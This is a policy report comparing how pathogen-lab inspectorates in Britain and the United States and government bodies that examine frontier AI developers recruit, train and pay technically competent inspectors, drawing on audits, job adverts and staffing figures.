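# Recruiting technically competent inspectors for biocontainment labs and for machine learning developers

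## What do inspectors of pathogen labs and AI developers examine, and what must they know?

An inspectorate is the staff of a public body who examine regulated sites or products and report whether they meet the rules. For decades, inspectorates have examined laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program registers and inspects laboratories that hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists as potentially severe threats to human, animal or plant health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the programme jointly. In Great Britain, specialist inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, do this work.

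Since 2023 a few governments have also set up bodies to examine frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both these bodies and the inspectorates for pathogen labs have a staffing problem, because inspectors must understand the work about as well as the people doing it, and anyone with that knowledge could take a job doing the work instead.

### Containment levels

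Regulators grade microbiology laboratories from 1 to 4 by the safeguards their work needs. These grades are called containment levels in Britain and biosafety levels (BSLs) in the United States. Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below (Lab Manager, *What Are Biosafety Levels?*). Level 1 is enough for harmless strains of *E. coli*. Level 2 covers pathogens such as *Salmonella* and HIV, and adds controlled access and biosafety cabinets, the ventilated enclosures in which staff open samples. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease through the air, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola and Marburg, which carry a high risk of life-threatening disease. Florida State University's *BSL-4* also defines Level 4 agents as having no available vaccine or therapy. Levels 3 and 4 are together called high containment.

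Much of the difference between the upper containment levels is in building engineering. *Special Provisions Relating to Biological Agents*, in the British rules of 1999 (since replaced), required a level 3 laboratory to be separate from other activities in the building, to be sealable for disinfection, and to pass its outgoing air through a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. A level 4 laboratory also had to filter incoming air, filter outgoing air twice, and admit people through an airlock. The University of Glasgow asks for level 3 rooms to be kept at lower pressure than their surroundings, so that air leaks inwards, and for the supply and extract systems to be interlocked, so that a fault cannot push air out of the room. An inspector needs to understand building engineering as well as microbiology to tell whether such a room works.

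The US Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities in 2024, of which 77% had biosafety level 3 laboratories and 3% had level 4 laboratories. It carried out 196 inspections that year.

### One inspection of a high-containment laboratory

Each registration lasts at most three years, and an inspection precedes every renewal. According to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, inspecting a small laboratory takes two inspectors about two days, while a large complex can take ten inspectors two weeks.

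According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018), inspectors start by reading the laboratory's registration, its safety and security plans, its earlier inspection reports and the corrections it promised. Where it helps, they also look up the scientists' grants and publications to see what the research is for. This step needs a microbiologist, who can tell, for example, whether the registration covers a published experiment that infected animals by aerosol. In 2018 the inspectors then toured the laboratory and left most of the other records until the end. The pandemic changed the order, and the Federal Select Agent Program (2022) described a hybrid format in which inspectors usually review records remotely and then visit to check containment, the inventory of pathogens and the decontamination systems.

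Inspectors work through checklists on site. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection* has separate checklists for level 3 laboratories, for level 4 laboratories where staff wear sealed suits, for security, training, records and incident response, and for single pathogens such as avian influenza virus. Inspectors walk through the ventilation plant as well as the laboratory, so they need someone who can judge airflow, filters and alarms. GAO found that APHIS had assigned ventilation inspections to a security specialist as an extra task, and that it hired a facilities specialist only in August 2017. HSE involves its inspectors earlier. *SPC/ADMIN/83* gives them a strategy for new high-containment buildings and major refurbishments, when faults such as a badly placed duct are less expensive to fix.

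Decontamination is a separate skill that combines engineering and microbiology. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had been mistakenly shipping live anthrax bacteria for twelve years, to nearly 200 other laboratories. An inspector who reads a procedure for killing spores has to ask how the laboratory knows it works. The programme told GAO that laboratories are responsible for validating their own procedures, though the revised rules of January 2017 added validation requirements.

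To assess security, inspectors check locks and barriers, confirm who has clearance, and count vials against the inventory. APHIS officials conceded that inspectors can verify a lock far more easily than they can verify that people carry out procedures safely. But even security checks require some knowledge of biology. Several experts whom GAO convened thought counting vials did little good, because a thief could take a trace from a vial and grow more, leaving the count unchanged.

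Inspectors learn about the second of these mainly through interviews. *The Strategy for Regulating Biological Agents in Great Britain* (Baldwin and Paton, 2012) describes a scenario that HSE researchers drew from accident reports. A worker was spinning plates of cells infected with a modified strain of *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, when the centrifuge made an odd noise and would not stop. The worker cut the power and opened the lid at once, and three people may have breathed in the bacteria. The paperwork would have passed an inspection, because the risk assessment specified sealed buckets inside the centrifuge and the code of practice specified a wait before opening it. The researchers put such scenarios to 35 staff at six level 3 laboratories. The staff mostly thought their written procedures were usable, and blamed lapses on time pressure, workload, thin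 staffing and poor training. The sample is small, and people may prefer to blame their workload. But to learn about lapses and their causes, an inspector has to know bench work well enough to ask, for example, what happens on a Friday afternoon when two people are off sick.

HSE inspectors begin with an office discussion of how the site manages safety, then visit the laboratory, meet employees and their representatives, and finish by presenting their findings.

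Finally, inspectors must know the law. American inspectors often assess a laboratory against a manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which its editors describe as advisory and not a regulatory document. Several laboratories complained to GAO that some inspectors had presented good practice as a regulatory requirement. This matters because the programme can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, as the Division of Select Agents and Toxins' *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* explains. HSE gives its biological inspectors legal training in addition to their scientific experience, because an inspection may lead to anything from spoken advice to a notice prohibiting the work, or a prosecution.

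### Examining a frontier developer

At a frontier developer, the hazard is mostly the model. A model consists of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. Examining a developer means testing models, reading safety documentation, checking how the company protects the weights, and interviewing staff.

The fullest official list of the skills involved comes from the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call for the team that enforces the EU's AI Act. The Commission sought technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and divided the technology specialists into ten sub-profiles. Matched to the four tasks, the profiles fall out roughly like this:

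| Task | What the examiner has to judge | Profiles in the Commission's call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards hold | AI and machine learning, AI safety, software engineering, risk areas (such as cyber, biological weapons or loss of control), sociotechnical research |
| Reading safety documentation | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions and meets the rules | AI audit and compliance, AI safety, legal officers |
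| Checking the security of weights | Whether an outsider or an employee could copy them | AI security, AI infrastructure |
| Interviewing staff | Whether the company does what its documents describe | Legal officers with experience of investigations, alongside technical staff |

The remaining sub-profiles, technical project managers and forecasters, serve all four tasks.

Testing takes the most varied skills. An evaluation, meaning a structured test of a model, starts from a question such as whether the model could help someone break into a company's network. Examiners need tasks that stand in for that ability, and they often have to build these themselves, whereas a laboratory inspector can borrow a calibrated pressure gauge. They give the model the tools it would have in real use, run it many times and grade the results. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the examiners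 failed to draw it out, and telling these apart takes someone who has worked closely with such models. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI-testing centre, has separate teams for cyber and for chemical and biological capabilities. Another team does red-teaming, which means attacking AI agents, for instance by trying to hijack them or get past their safeguards. A further team checks the benchmarks, including whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

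Reviewing AI developers' documentation is more like the familiar records check. It covers their risk assessments, their own test results and their safeguards. A lawyer can see whether a required section is missing, but only someone who has run evaluations is likely to notice that the company tested an earlier version of the model or gave it too few attempts at a task.

Securing model weights poses a problem similar to that of the vials, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. The Commission asks its security specialists to know about weight security, security auditing and confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. The infrastructure specialists know the chips and data centres that hold the weights.

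The Commission's call barely mentions interviewing. None of the ten technical sub-profiles refers to it, and experience of regulatory enforcement is an asset but not a requirement for technology specialists, whereas legal officers must have hands-on experience of compliance checks, audits or investigations. The Commission therefore relies on mixed case teams, with the investigator and the engineer in the same room. HSE instead trains its scientists to investigate. The Commission's arrangement may work equally well, but it needs two people where HSE can send one, and the engineer has to recognise a poor answer while there is still time to follow it up.

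### What the AI bodies may demand

Of the three public bodies that matter most here, only the EU AI Office can compel a company to act. The Office, part of the European Commission, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models, request information and measures from the companies that provide them, and apply sanctions. The recruitment call also lists orders for corrective action and fines. Select agent inspectors can arrive unannounced at any registered laboratory, but neither source mentions a similar right to visit a developer's offices.

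The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models but has no statutory power to inspect the companies that make them. It reports priority access to leading models and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, but its access depends on the companies' consent. CAISSI, known as CAISI until 2026, also lacks this power, and leading companies work with it "on a voluntary basis" to evaluate their most capable models before release. Private evaluators also work inside some developers by agreement.

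Most AI inspection is therefore still voluntary testing. A company that refused testing by AISI or CAISI would lose a useful outside check and perhaps some goodwill, whereas a laboratory that refused inspection by the Federal Select Agent Program could lose its registration. European regulators' powers are the exception, and they are only months old.

### Expertise and independence

GAO judges oversight of this kind, where accidents are rare but could do great harm, by five elements. It had used them for nuclear safety and for oil and gas before it applied them to pathogens:

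- Independence: the overseer is structurally separate from the organisations it oversees.
- Ability to perform reviews: it has the access and working knowledge to check compliance.
- Technical expertise: it has enough staff who can make sound assessments of safety and security.
- Transparency: it gives key information to those whom the operations most affect.
- Enforcement authority: it has clear and sufficient power to require compliance.

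AISI and CAISSI have no enforcement authority over developers and depend on their cooperation to perform reviews. Hiring cannot solve either problem, but it can improve technical expertise, so the rest of the comparison focuses on expertise.

Expertise and independence are separate because an inspectorate can have either without the other. Staff at most of the laboratories GAO interviewed thought the American inspectors generally knew their subject. The programme still fell short on independence, because CDC and APHIS own laboratories it inspects. An office of career lawyers with no ties to any laboratory would be independent but lack technical expertise.

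Independence and expertise can conflict. CDC and APHIS agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead every inspection of a CDC-owned laboratory, so that CDC would not be judging itself. CDC's inspectors kept taking part because they have the expertise in human pathogens. Some APHIS inspectors told GAO that they lacked the knowledge for parts of an inspection and depended on CDC colleagues, which GAO considered a conflict-of-interest concern when the laboratory was CDC's own. An inspectorate that lacks expertise will borrow it, often from the organisation it is inspecting. HSE avoids much of this problem because it is an independent agency with its own microbiologists, but this requires it to employ enough specialists and keep their knowledge current.

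### How quickly the knowledge ages

Pathogen regulators have the easier task on that last point. CDC and the National Institutes of Health first released their biosafety manual in 1984. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes* (2021) dates the fifth edition to 2009 and the sixth to 2020, so an inspector could work from the same edition for eleven years. Editions are a rough measure of change, and they lag behind laboratory practice. CDC inspectors told GAO that they needed more training to keep up with new techniques and equipment. Still, anyone who inspects a level 4 laboratory today would recognize the filters, airlocks and sealable rooms in the 1999 British rules.

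AI changes roughly ten times faster than that. AISI found that two recent models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured the gap at six to ten months. A capability that only a few companies' models have in January may be available for anyone to download by summer, and a test written to detect it may by then be too easy to distinguish one model from another. The Commission's call closed in September 2026 for posts in 2027, so its new specialists will probably start work on models that did not exist when they applied. A pathogen regulator can keep a microbiologist's knowledge current with courses, but an AI inspectorate needs people who continue to build and test models after they join, or a steady supply of recruits who have just come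 from that work.

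## How do pathogen regulators recruit, train and keep their inspectors?

HSE and the Federal Select Agent Program both hire people with advanced scientific training and then teach them the rules. HSE describes this process in its job adverts. Most public information about the American process comes from auditors, who studied it closely between 2015 and 2018, after CDC and the Defense Department had each mishandled dangerous pathogens.

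### The British route

HSE's biological inspectors work in its Microbiology and Biotechnology Unit, which covers laboratories across Great Britain. In September 2024 the unit was recruiting a molecular biologist. The job advert, *Specialist Inspector of Health and Safety*, required a PhD in a molecular biological science, and HSE would not assess applications without one. Applicants also needed peer-reviewed publications, extensive practical experience of modern molecular and genetic modification techniques, and an understanding of how to work safely in a laboratory at containment level 2, 3 or 4.

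A scientist who had only worked at level 2 could meet that last condition. HSE listed high-containment laboratories among the subjects in which a recruit should be able to become proficient later. The unit wanted depth in one science and was prepared to teach much of the rest. It did not ask for experience of inspection, law or regulation.

HSE scored each CV together with a 1,250-word personal statement, and planned to see shortlisted candidates in Leeds for an interview, a presentation and a written exercise. Candidates would get the presentation topic in advance but see the written exercise only on the day. These tests suit the job because an inspector has to explain a technical fault to a laboratory's managers, defend the finding when senior scientists dispute it, and write it up for readers who are not scientists.

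The successful candidate then enters a two-year Specialist Training Programme, which they must pass. The programme includes in-depth legal training and assessment in occupational health and safety, taken while the recruit is still on probation. Alongside the programme, recruits receive technical training in regulating major hazards and learn the rest on the job. HSE scheduled the interviews for early November 2024, so the recruit could not have finished the programme before late 2026.

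Besides carrying out routine inspections, inspectors investigate accidents, take enforcement action, and prepare technical reports and expert evidence for legal proceedings. A case that the science supports could still fail because an interview was badly recorded.

HSE was already recruiting this way in 2012, when all 11 of its operational inspectors for biological agents had worked in microbiology, biotechnology, biosafety or genetic modification before training as regulatory inspectors. In the Healthcare Infection Society's *How does the HSE investigate and enforce*, the unit says its members have experience in research, clinical and industrial bioscience, so they come from much the same range of workplaces that they inspect.

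HSE has a practical reason to train scientists in law rather than lawyers in science. Health and safety law is written down, and HSE can teach and examine it within two years. A doctorate alone usually takes longer, and some of the most useful knowledge, such as which shortcuts people are tempted to take at the end of a long day, comes only from working in a lab.

The route is slow, however, and draws on a small pool. HSE would not sponsor a visa, asked for three years of continuous residence in the UK, and needed someone willing to travel around the country with regular nights away, for a salary of £43,765. In a unit of 11, one resignation removes 9% of the inspectors, and a replacement needs two years of training. HSE keeps candidates on a reserve list for up to 12 months, which shortens the search but not the training. The advert is good evidence of what HSE wants in an inspector, but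 it doesn't show how many suitable people applied or how long inspectors stay.

Some of an inspector's duties should help keep their knowledge current. Inspectors review laboratories' proposals and risk assessments for work with hazardous or genetically modified organisms, so they see new techniques as laboratories adopt them. They also write guidance, train others and advise on emerging diseases. But none of the listed duties involves running experiments, and reading about a technique is a poor substitute for using it. An AI inspectorate could copy the order in which HSE teaches its inspectors more easily than the timetable, because developers may release several generations of models in two years.

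### American inspectors in 2017

CDC and APHIS hired inspectors with similar levels of education. GAO found in 2017 that the vast majority of the programme's inspectors had advanced degrees, with many at CDC holding doctorates in microbiology or a related field and many at APHIS holding doctorates in veterinary medicine. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department, reviewed CDC's inspections in *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017). It found that CDC's inspectors must complete required training before they inspect anything, and that they work in teams that divide tasks such as checking records and drafting the report.

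The two agencies struggled to get enough of these people. In August 2017, 7 of the CDC unit's 51 inspector posts were vacant. APHIS had 7 inspectors in 2015 and 11 posts by 2017, and used a contingency fund to pay for the added posts. CDC inspected 161 sites in 2014 and 144 in 2015, and told HHS OIG that the number fell because fewer inspectors were available.

Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle at CDC. The unit received about $21.5 million in fiscal year 2016, or roughly $420,000 for each of the 51 inspector posts, though the money also had to cover all other staff and expenses. GAO reported that CDC had secured the resources for its 2016 workforce plan and was still working to fill the posts. APHIS, by contrast, described a long struggle with inadequate resources in its own 2016 review.

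The workload made it hard to recruit and keep inspectors. They visited laboratories, wrote up the results, processed changes to registrations and explained the rules to laboratory staff. They often spent 30% to 50% of their time travelling, and sometimes more. CDC capped travel at 40%. APHIS had no cap, and its inspectors generally travelled for 50% to 75% of their time.

Alexander (2017) interviewed a few CDC inspectors for *Behind the Clipboard*, a post on a CDC blog. They described inspections that lasted about three days and took place roughly once a month, though one inspector had carried out 26 in a year. Another had to shower and change clothes 17 times during one inspection, because some laboratories require this of anyone who leaves. Twelve three-day visits, with a day of travel before and after each, would take up about a quarter of a working year. That is a little below GAO's range,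 perhaps because the longest inspections take far more than three days. Twenty-six such visits would take up more than half the year.

Inspection reports were late as a result. In 2016 CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to issue a report, and 27% of reports missed the 30-day target, down from 36% in 2015. APHIS's reports took 36 days on average in 2014, and some took more than 100. CDC named workload as a key reason, along with scheduling and the extra time that severe violations require. A late report can delay repairs to faults that inspectors found. Slow paperwork also held up research. One laboratory told GAO that it had lost a grant because the programme took more than a year to approve a change to its registration.

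Officials and agency documents also blamed the workload for problems in retaining staff. Each departure can make the problem worse by leaving more travel for those who remain. The workload also forced some staff to work outside their expertise, as with the APHIS security specialist who had to inspect ventilation. Even after the new hiring, officials doubted that the programme could respond to accidents like those of 2014 and 2015 and still complete its annual inspections.

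### How many laboratories fall to each inspector

GAO counted 276 registered laboratories at the end of 2016. With 44 CDC inspectors and all 11 APHIS inspector posts filled, there were about five laboratories per inspector. This ratio treats every inspector as full-time and ignores the eight months between the laboratory and staff counts. It also follows GAO in counting each registered organisation as one laboratory, even if it has several.

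| | Laboratories | Inspectors | Laboratories per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme, with the vacancies of August 2017 | 276 | 55 | 5.0 |
| Whole programme, if CDC had filled every post | 276 | 62 | 4.5 |
| CDC's share | about 232 | 44 | 5.3 |
| APHIS's share | about 44 | 11 | 4.0 |

The two agencies' shares are estimates that apply the 2024 split of registered organisations, 84% with CDC and 16% with APHIS, from CDC's *Protecting Public Health Through Regulations, Inspections, and Monitoring* (2026). The number of inspectors is also slightly uncertain. CDC estimated that it had 40 in March 2017, according to HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018), which would give the programme 5.4 laboratories per inspector.

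Five laboratories per inspector is a heavier load than it may sound, because inspectors travel in teams and return to many sites. CDC alone carried out 165 inspections in 2015. Only 55% of its inspections from 2013 to 2015 were routine ones for renewing a registration, while 26% checked whether laboratories had corrected earlier faults. If 40 inspectors each go out once a month, they make 480 trips a year, enough to send about three people to each of 165 inspections. That average is plausible, since a small laboratory needs two inspectors and a large complex can need ten, but the schedule leaves few people free for an emergency.

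The ratio is also misleading about which agency was busier. APHIS had fewer laboratories per inspector than CDC, but its inspectors travelled more, probably in part because of joint inspections. Of the 196 inspections in 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program attributes 119 to CDC, 24 to APHIS and 53 to both together, so CDC took part in 172 and APHIS in 77. Dividing these totals by the 2017 staff numbers gives about four inspections per CDC inspector and seven per APHIS inspector, even if each agency sent only one person each time. These figures are rough because the staff numbers may have changed since 2017. Still, a regulator that plans its staffing by the number of sites alone is likely to hire too few people.

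Britain appears to have far more laboratories per inspector than the United States. It had 434 registered high-containment laboratories in July 2017, or 39 for each of the 11 inspectors HSE had in 2012. Those two figures are five years apart, and they may not be comparable with the American ones, since one American registration can cover several laboratories. HSE does not try to visit every site, and its officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do so. It inspects every level 4 laboratory at least once a year and chooses among the level 3 laboratories according to risk. Its inspectors also spend less time than the Americans checking inventories of vials.

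Canada's Centre for Biosecurity, which licenses work with human pathogens, also schedules inspections by risk. It inspects level 4 laboratories at least once a year and aims to inspect level 3 laboratories at least every three years. Canada had only 63 licensed high-containment laboratories in June 2017, so this schedule requires slightly more than 20 inspections a year. GAO did not report how many inspectors the Centre had, so a ratio cannot be calculated for Canada.

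### How inspectors' knowledge falls behind

Inspectors who come straight from a laboratory arrive with current knowledge, but it gradually goes out of date. CDC's inspectors and APHIS officials both told GAO that they needed more training to keep up. The APHIS officials also said they needed training in decontamination and the engineering of laboratory buildings.

Scientists usually keep up with their fields through conferences and outside courses, but inspectors at CDC and APHIS rarely attended any. Travel and workload left them little time, and they had to compete with their agencies' other scientists for training money. The agencies gave priority to people who were presenting at a conference, which inspectors seldom do because scientific conferences are not about inspection work. HSE may be better protected against this, since its officials told GAO that its independence lets it define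 its own budget and staffing needs. However, this is an inference from how HSE is organised, not from data on how much training its inspectors receive.

Both American agencies also had few people to organise training. CDC had one training post for the programme, and its training strategy called for three more. By August 2017 CDC was hiring for one of them. APHIS had never had a training coordinator dedicated to the programme and generally relied on CDC, whose courses did not always cover inspecting animal facilities. APHIS gave two inspectors additional training for level 4 laboratories in 2016 and obtained funds for a coordinator in 2017.

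Internal reviews at CDC in 2015 and APHIS in 2016 also found that inspectors differed in their knowledge of the regulations, their skills and their approach to inspections, both within each agency and between the two. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, a summary of the 2015 review, recommended identifying the checklist items that inspectors could answer with a number, and concentrating training and coordination on the items that require judgement. The reviewers also asked for staffing and retention plans.

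HHS OIG examined one such judgement. Registered laboratories must inspect themselves every year, and CDC's inspectors check that they have done it properly. The auditors surveyed 24 CDC inspectors in March 2017, and 21 reported that unclear requirements or insufficient training made it hard for CDC to check self-inspections objectively and consistently. Of those 21, 17 mentioned training. Ten inspectors and 11 of the 21 laboratories surveyed reported that CDC inspectors applied the requirement inconsistently. One laboratory complained that an inspector had cited it for things that other inspectors had accepted. The auditors chose inspectors who had visited particular sites in 2015, so the sample was not random, but it included more than half of CDC's inspectors.

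More training could have solved only part of this problem, because inspectors cannot apply a rule consistently if their agency has not made it clear. The regulations had 22 sections, and the programme's website and guidance did not clearly state which of them a laboratory's own inspection had to cover. CDC officials told the auditors that it had to cover ten. HHS OIG recommended clearer requirements and more training for inspectors, and suggested moving inspectors between teams to spread good practices. CDC agreed to the recommendations.

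Some variation in inspectors' judgments comes with the job. The inspectors Alexander interviewed had visited a laboratory with equipment that could process 800 pounds of peanut butter, and another where muffins and dog biscuits were laid out for testing. One inspector had learned not to wear a rustling protective suit near an elk. "You have to figure out how the regulations apply to every situation," they told her. Two competent inspectors could reach different conclusions in such places, especially if they had few chances to compare notes.

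The American inspectors' grasp of the regulations was therefore a bigger problem than their science, which most laboratories respected. This makes HSE's legal training, which includes an assessment that recruits must pass, look valuable. But the comparison is uneven, because the British evidence is mostly HSE's own description of its training, while the American evidence comes from outside auditors as well as internal reviews. Even the American reviewers relied largely on what inspectors, officials and laboratories told them, rather than on tests of what the inspectors knew.

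### What has changed since 2017

In 2017 CDC and APHIS planned their staffing separately. A senior CDC official told GAO that the programme had always been in "reactive mode". GAO recommended that the agencies develop a joint workforce plan that assessed the whole programme's staffing and training needs.

GAO has since closed the recommendation to both agencies as implemented. The agencies assessed training needs together in December 2017, and by October 2019 APHIS had carried out a joint assessment of staffing, mainly for inspections. In September 2020 they introduced 12 courses for new inspectors and 6 for experienced ones. Since 2019 the programme has also used its new information system to see where it needs people and to move staff. GAO accepted these separate assessments and courses although it had asked for a single plan. The courses for experienced inspectors respond most directly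 to the problem of knowledge going out of date, but offering them does not show that inspectors now know the rules better or apply them more consistently.

By September 2020 the programme had also begun scheduling inspections according to two scores, one based on the organisation's size and the pathogens it holds, and the other on its past violations. This brings the programme closer to HSE's practice of sending inspectors where the risk is greatest, although every American laboratory still needs an inspection before it can renew its registration.

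Inspection reports now arrive much faster. The Federal Select Agent Program issued every report within its 30-day target in 2022, 2023 and 2024, whereas CDC had missed the target for more than a quarter of its reports in 2016. Better staffing may have contributed, but so may other changes. The number of registered organisations fell by 17%, from 276 at the end of 2016 to 230 in 2024. Inspectors also began to do some of their work remotely, and officials had hoped that the new information system would save time. Prompt reports are a sign that staff are keeping up with the workload, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the inspections.

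The current number of inspectors is harder to establish. In February 2026 CDC described its staff as experts in laboratory safety and security but gave no headcount, and the programme's summary for 2024 doesn't give one either. If there were still 55 inspectors in 2024, as in 2017, each would have had about 4.2 of the 230 registered organisations. The CDC division also issues permits for importing infectious material (2,526 in 2024) and inspects laboratories that apply for them.

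### The federal staff cuts of 2025

CDC lost many employees in 2025, but there is little sign that its laboratory inspectors were among them. *More Than 460 CDC Workers Reinstated After Layoffs* (Edwards, 2025) reports that about 2,400 people at the agency lost their jobs in the first wave of cuts, and that the agency took back more than 460 of them in June. The government closed whole programmes on subjects such as lead poisoning, smoking and workplace safety.

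A second round of layoffs came in October, during a government shutdown. More than 1,300 CDC employees received dismissal notices, and the agency soon revoked about 700 of them, according to union figures in Fortune (2025). AABB's *CDC Begins Layoffs Amid Government Shutdown* (2025) listed the units affected, among them the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which investigates outbreaks, and the National Center for Immunization and Respiratory Diseases. The list does not include the Office of Readiness and Response, which houses the inspectors. Such lists can be incomplete, and they would not show inspectors who resigned or posts that CDC left vacant. Consultant360 reported that the government rescinded the October notices in November.

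During the shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, the departments that run the Federal Select Agent Program had limited staff because Congress had not approved their funding. The programme issued 164 inspection reports that year, and 88% met the target. It attributed 19 of the 20 late reports to the lapse in funding. Those 19 took between 38 and 57 business days, far less than the slowest reports of 2016.

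The programme probably also carried out fewer inspections in 2025. Seven of the 164 reports covered inspections from 2024, and 12 inspections from December 2025 were still awaiting reports at the end of the year. That suggests about 169 inspections in 2025, 14% fewer than the 196 in 2024, if both years' figures count inspections in the same way. Operations were limited for 43 days, or 12% of the year, so the shutdown could explain most of the fall without any permanent loss of inspectors.

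## How wide are the pay gaps, and how scarce are the people?

HSE pays its specialist inspectors about as much as a public laboratory pays the safety manager who deals with them. Government AI bodies pay much less than the organisations they examine. The average employee of a frontier developer receives roughly 8 to 22 times the midpoint of the salary range these bodies advertise. Most of the difference is equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them, but cash pay alone is still about 3 to 7.5 times as high.

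### Pathogen inspectors and safety managers

In 2024 HSE advertised its molecular biology post at £50,728. The advert also mentioned a salary of £43,765 in a paragraph about pensions, and HSE's pension contribution of £12,678 is 28.97% of that lower figure. The £6,963 difference may be an allowance that does not count towards the pension, or £43,765 may be the bottom of a pay range.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was offering more by June 2026, when applications closed for two posts in its job advert *Specialist Inspector*. The posts were for occupational hygienists, who assess workers' exposure to hazards such as asbestos and legionella, and the salary was £55,063 to £66,338. These inspectors have the same job title as the molecular biologist and also go through the Specialist Training Programme, so their pay is a reasonable guide to what a new biological inspector would earn now.

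The nearest equivalent at a regulated laboratory is the person who prepares it for HSE's visits. In September 2025 the UK Health Security Agency, a government body, was recruiting one at Porton Down, its scientific campus near Salisbury. According to the agency's *Safety Manager*, the recruit would lead on HSE inspections, plan the response to their findings and manage three safety coordinators. The job covered two divisions with about 300 staff and more than 100 laboratories at containment levels 2 and 3. It paid £54,416 to £64,485.

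HSE's 2026 pay range is 1% higher at the bottom and 3% higher at the top than the safety manager's range at Porton Down, a gap that one annual pay rise there could close. The safety manager's pay was 7% to 27% higher than the £50,728 that HSE advertised in 2024. Laboratory pay is therefore close to inspector pay, and at most about 1.3 times the 2024 headline salary. Junior safety staff earn less than inspectors. The UK Health Security Agency's *Safety Coordinator* (2025) offered £40,661 to £46,613, so a coordinator with the right qualifications would earn at least 18% more at HSE.

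However, few coordinators would have those qualifications. HSE required its molecular biologist to have a PhD and publications, whereas Porton Down accepted a bachelor's degree in biology, or relevant safety experience, for both posts. HSE pays about the same as Porton Down but requires higher qualifications, and a scientist with a doctorate may have better-paid options than managing safety at a public laboratory.

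Both employers are public, which may be the main reason the gap is so small. A vaccine manufacturer sets its own pay and might offer its biosafety manager much more than Porton Down does. But the private premium would have to be very large to resemble the one in AI. Even if a manufacturer paid double the Porton Down maximum, or £128,970, that would be only 1.9 times the top of HSE's range.

The American evidence on the pay gap is indirect. Officials blamed workload for the difficulty of keeping inspectors. That would be surprising if laboratories routinely offered inspectors several times their pay, but laboratories may still offer somewhat more.

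### What government AI bodies pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff £65,000 to £145,000, and the top figure is more than twice HSE's maximum. This pay consists of a base salary plus a "technical allowance". The table gives the rates from AISI's advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which closed in July 2026, and the employer's pension contribution calculated from those rates.

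| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

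AISI's base salaries look like ordinary civil service pay. At level 5 the base is close to the middle of the range for an HSE inspector, and at level 3 it is below the lowest salary HSE offered its molecular biologist in 2024. The allowance makes up 39% to 50% of total pay. AISI says the job falls outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data staff because it needs in-depth expertise in frontier AI.

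The allowance tops up base salary to a fixed total. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listed the same totals with lower base salaries and higher allowances. By July, the base at level 7 had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. A rise in base pay therefore gives new recruits at AISI a slightly larger pension contribution, worth about £1,700 a year at level 7, but no increase in the total of salary and allowance.

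AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to each employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. It does not give a reason, but the reason is probably cost. HSE describes the civil service pension as a defined benefit scheme, in which the employer promises a retirement income based on salary and length of service. If the allowance counted, a supplement intended for today's job market would raise the pensions the government owes for decades. The contribution for someone at level 7 would also almost double, from £21,600 to £42,000 a year. For a candidate comparing offers, the advertised 28.97% amounts to only 15% of base salary plus allowance at level 7.

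In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, offered salaries of $121,785 to $197,200 for staff to evaluate American and foreign AI systems and build the software for doing so (*Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026). At an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, that range starts about 40% higher than AISI's but ends at nearly the same point.

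The EU AI Office pays the least before tax. Its job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay very little tax, so the salaries are worth more than they appear. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave the Office little room to raise an offer for one valuable candidate. AISI can use its allowance to raise such an offer.

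### What frontier developers pay

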